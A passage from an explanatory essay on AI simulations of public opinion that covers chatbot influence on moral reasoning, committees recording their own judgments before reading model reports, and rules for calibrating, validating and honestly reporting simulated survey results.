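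People moved towards the principles of the chatbot they had talked to. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their reliance on rules and 0.98 in their reliance on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues take the lasting differences as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so some participants may have remembered their earlier answers.

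In the second experiment, 274 Americans either talked to one of the chatbots or judged the dilemmas alone. They then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed, including compulsory organ donation, mandatory vaccination and quarantine. The rule-based chatbot made people rely more on moral rules, and this shift was linked to less support for 10 of the policies and less willingness to vote for each of the 11. The other chatbot's influence on moral reasoning had no significant link to support for any policy. These links come from a statistical model of whether the chatbots changed policy views by changing moral reasoning, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups.

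A single figure, such as "60% of residents approve", would probably influence people less than a discussion of 20 dilemmas. But a committee's model could also supply reasons, and people often find a model's moral reasoning impressive. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that people rated GPT-4o's moral advice above an expert ethicist's. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes another study, in which a nationally representative sample compared moral explanations by GPT and by college-educated adults. The raters didn't know who had written each answer, so they weren't just deferring to a machine. Good explanations may well help a committee think, but they don't show that a prediction of public opinion is accurate, and a committee could easily trust a report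 because it is persuasive.

### Recording human judgments first

The simplest protection is for people to record their own judgments before they see the model's. In the survey example, seeing the predictions first could also distort the corrected estimate. If the 400 residents had read that 60% of people like them approve, some might have changed their answers, raising approval from 48% to 52%. The model's measured error would then shrink from 12 points to 8, which would raise the corrected estimate from 50% to 54%. The hospital might also conclude that the model was more accurate than it was.

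Each member of an ethics committee could write down a provisional verdict and the main reasons for it before opening a report from a system like Chat-IRB. Members could still change their minds, and often should if the report includes a risk they missed. The committee would then have a record of what members noticed unaided, what the model added and who changed their mind. Without the first set of notes, nobody could tell whether members agreed with the model because it was accurate or because it was persuasive.

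Having members judge each case before they see the model's prediction takes time, which such systems are supposed to save. A busy committee could show members the prediction first on most routine applications and keep a random sample for them to judge unaided. The sample has to be random because members would otherwise tend to pick unusual cases, and the model's error rate on those might be a poor guide to its error rate on the rest.

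Judging without the model's predictions also keeps committee members in practice. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) worry that political parties that routinely simulate focus groups will lose the ability to interpret real ones, for example to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. Continuing to employ experts would not prevent this if campaigns stopped relying on their judgment. An ethics committee could similarly keep all its members and still get worse at noticing what a model misses.

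### Rules for using simulations

Statistical correction doesn't settle who may commission a simulation or what it may decide. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three preconditions:

1. Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. They should have no significant role in a decision unless developers have checked them against what those communities report, gathered the data for calibration with their participation, and stated what the model can't capture.
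2. Do not simulate people without their participation. Communities should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help validate it, and have a formal chance to contest its interpretation.
3. Do not simulate without accountability. The record should show who made each important choice, the party that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people whom the decision affects should have a way to challenge it.

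An accurate model can be dangerous too. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulation of immigrants that could improve public services or help a government plan harsher deportations. A hospital could likewise use an accurate model to look for the least generous rule that patients would accept without protest. Prediction-powered inference doesn't prevent such misuse, because it only improves the forecast.

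The three preconditions would be excessive for some uses. Staff who only want to know whether a survey question is confusing have little reason to design the simulation with residents first. For a triage rule, meeting all three could cost more than asking people directly. If so, that would be a good reason to ask them, since the simulation would have been cheaper only because it left people out.

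Luo and colleagues also treat any disagreement between a model and a community's own reports as a failure of the model, which goes too far because the people who come to a meeting may not represent their community. A hospital would do better to combine a random sample, which shows how common a view is, with a review by the people affected, who may notice that the question itself is wrong.

Novelli and colleagues adjust their requirements to the stakes. They wrote their rules for political parties, and the hospital examples in this table are adaptations.

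| Use | Example at the hospital | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Internal exploration | Listing possible objections | Prompted personas, or simulated people based on real data |
| Limited, reversible decisions | Choosing the wording of a leaflet | Simulated people based on real data, preferably with a human check |
| High-stakes decisions | Comparing final versions of a triage rule | Simulation calibrated with human answers, then tests with real people before any decision |
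| Learning how people form their views | Finding out why residents fear a rule | A discussion among real people, whatever the stakes |

The last row applies at every level of risk because simulated groups tend to suppress minority views and drift towards a model's default opinions. Novelli told Karpas that a party should not rely on a simulated focus group for a high-stakes decision such as whether to enter an alliance. Triage is also high-stakes, so under these rules the hospital could use a simulation to help decide what to test, but not to authorise the policy.

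The table doesn't specify how many real people a test needs, but the statistical methods can help determine the number. Before running the model, the hospital could decide how large an error it would tolerate for the whole town and for each important group, then recruit enough people to detect larger errors.

It should also fix the model, the prompt and the analysis in advance. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one produces the result the faction wants. The danger is greater with simulations than with surveys because another run costs almost nothing. Someone other than the rule's supporters should therefore have access to all the raw results, including those from abandoned runs.

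The public needs some of this information too. Reputable pollsters already publish their questions, when they asked them and how they chose respondents. For simulations, Luo and colleagues call for reports on each model's development and deployment, covering who built it, whom they consulted, how they validated it, who should interpret the results, and how past uses turned out. Developers would update the reports as they applied the model to new problems.

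In the example, the hospital would mislead people if it announced the views of "10,400 residents", much as Heartland Forward did when it presented simulated answers as the views of Americans. To be honest, it should report in its headline that 400 residents answered and 48% of them approved. It could then add that predictions for another 10,000 moved the estimate to 50%, and that the model alone had been 12 points too high. It should also publish the error for each group next to the number of people in that group who answered. Disabled residents could then see that the figure for them rested on 40 answers, and ask the hospital to collect more before it adopted the rule.
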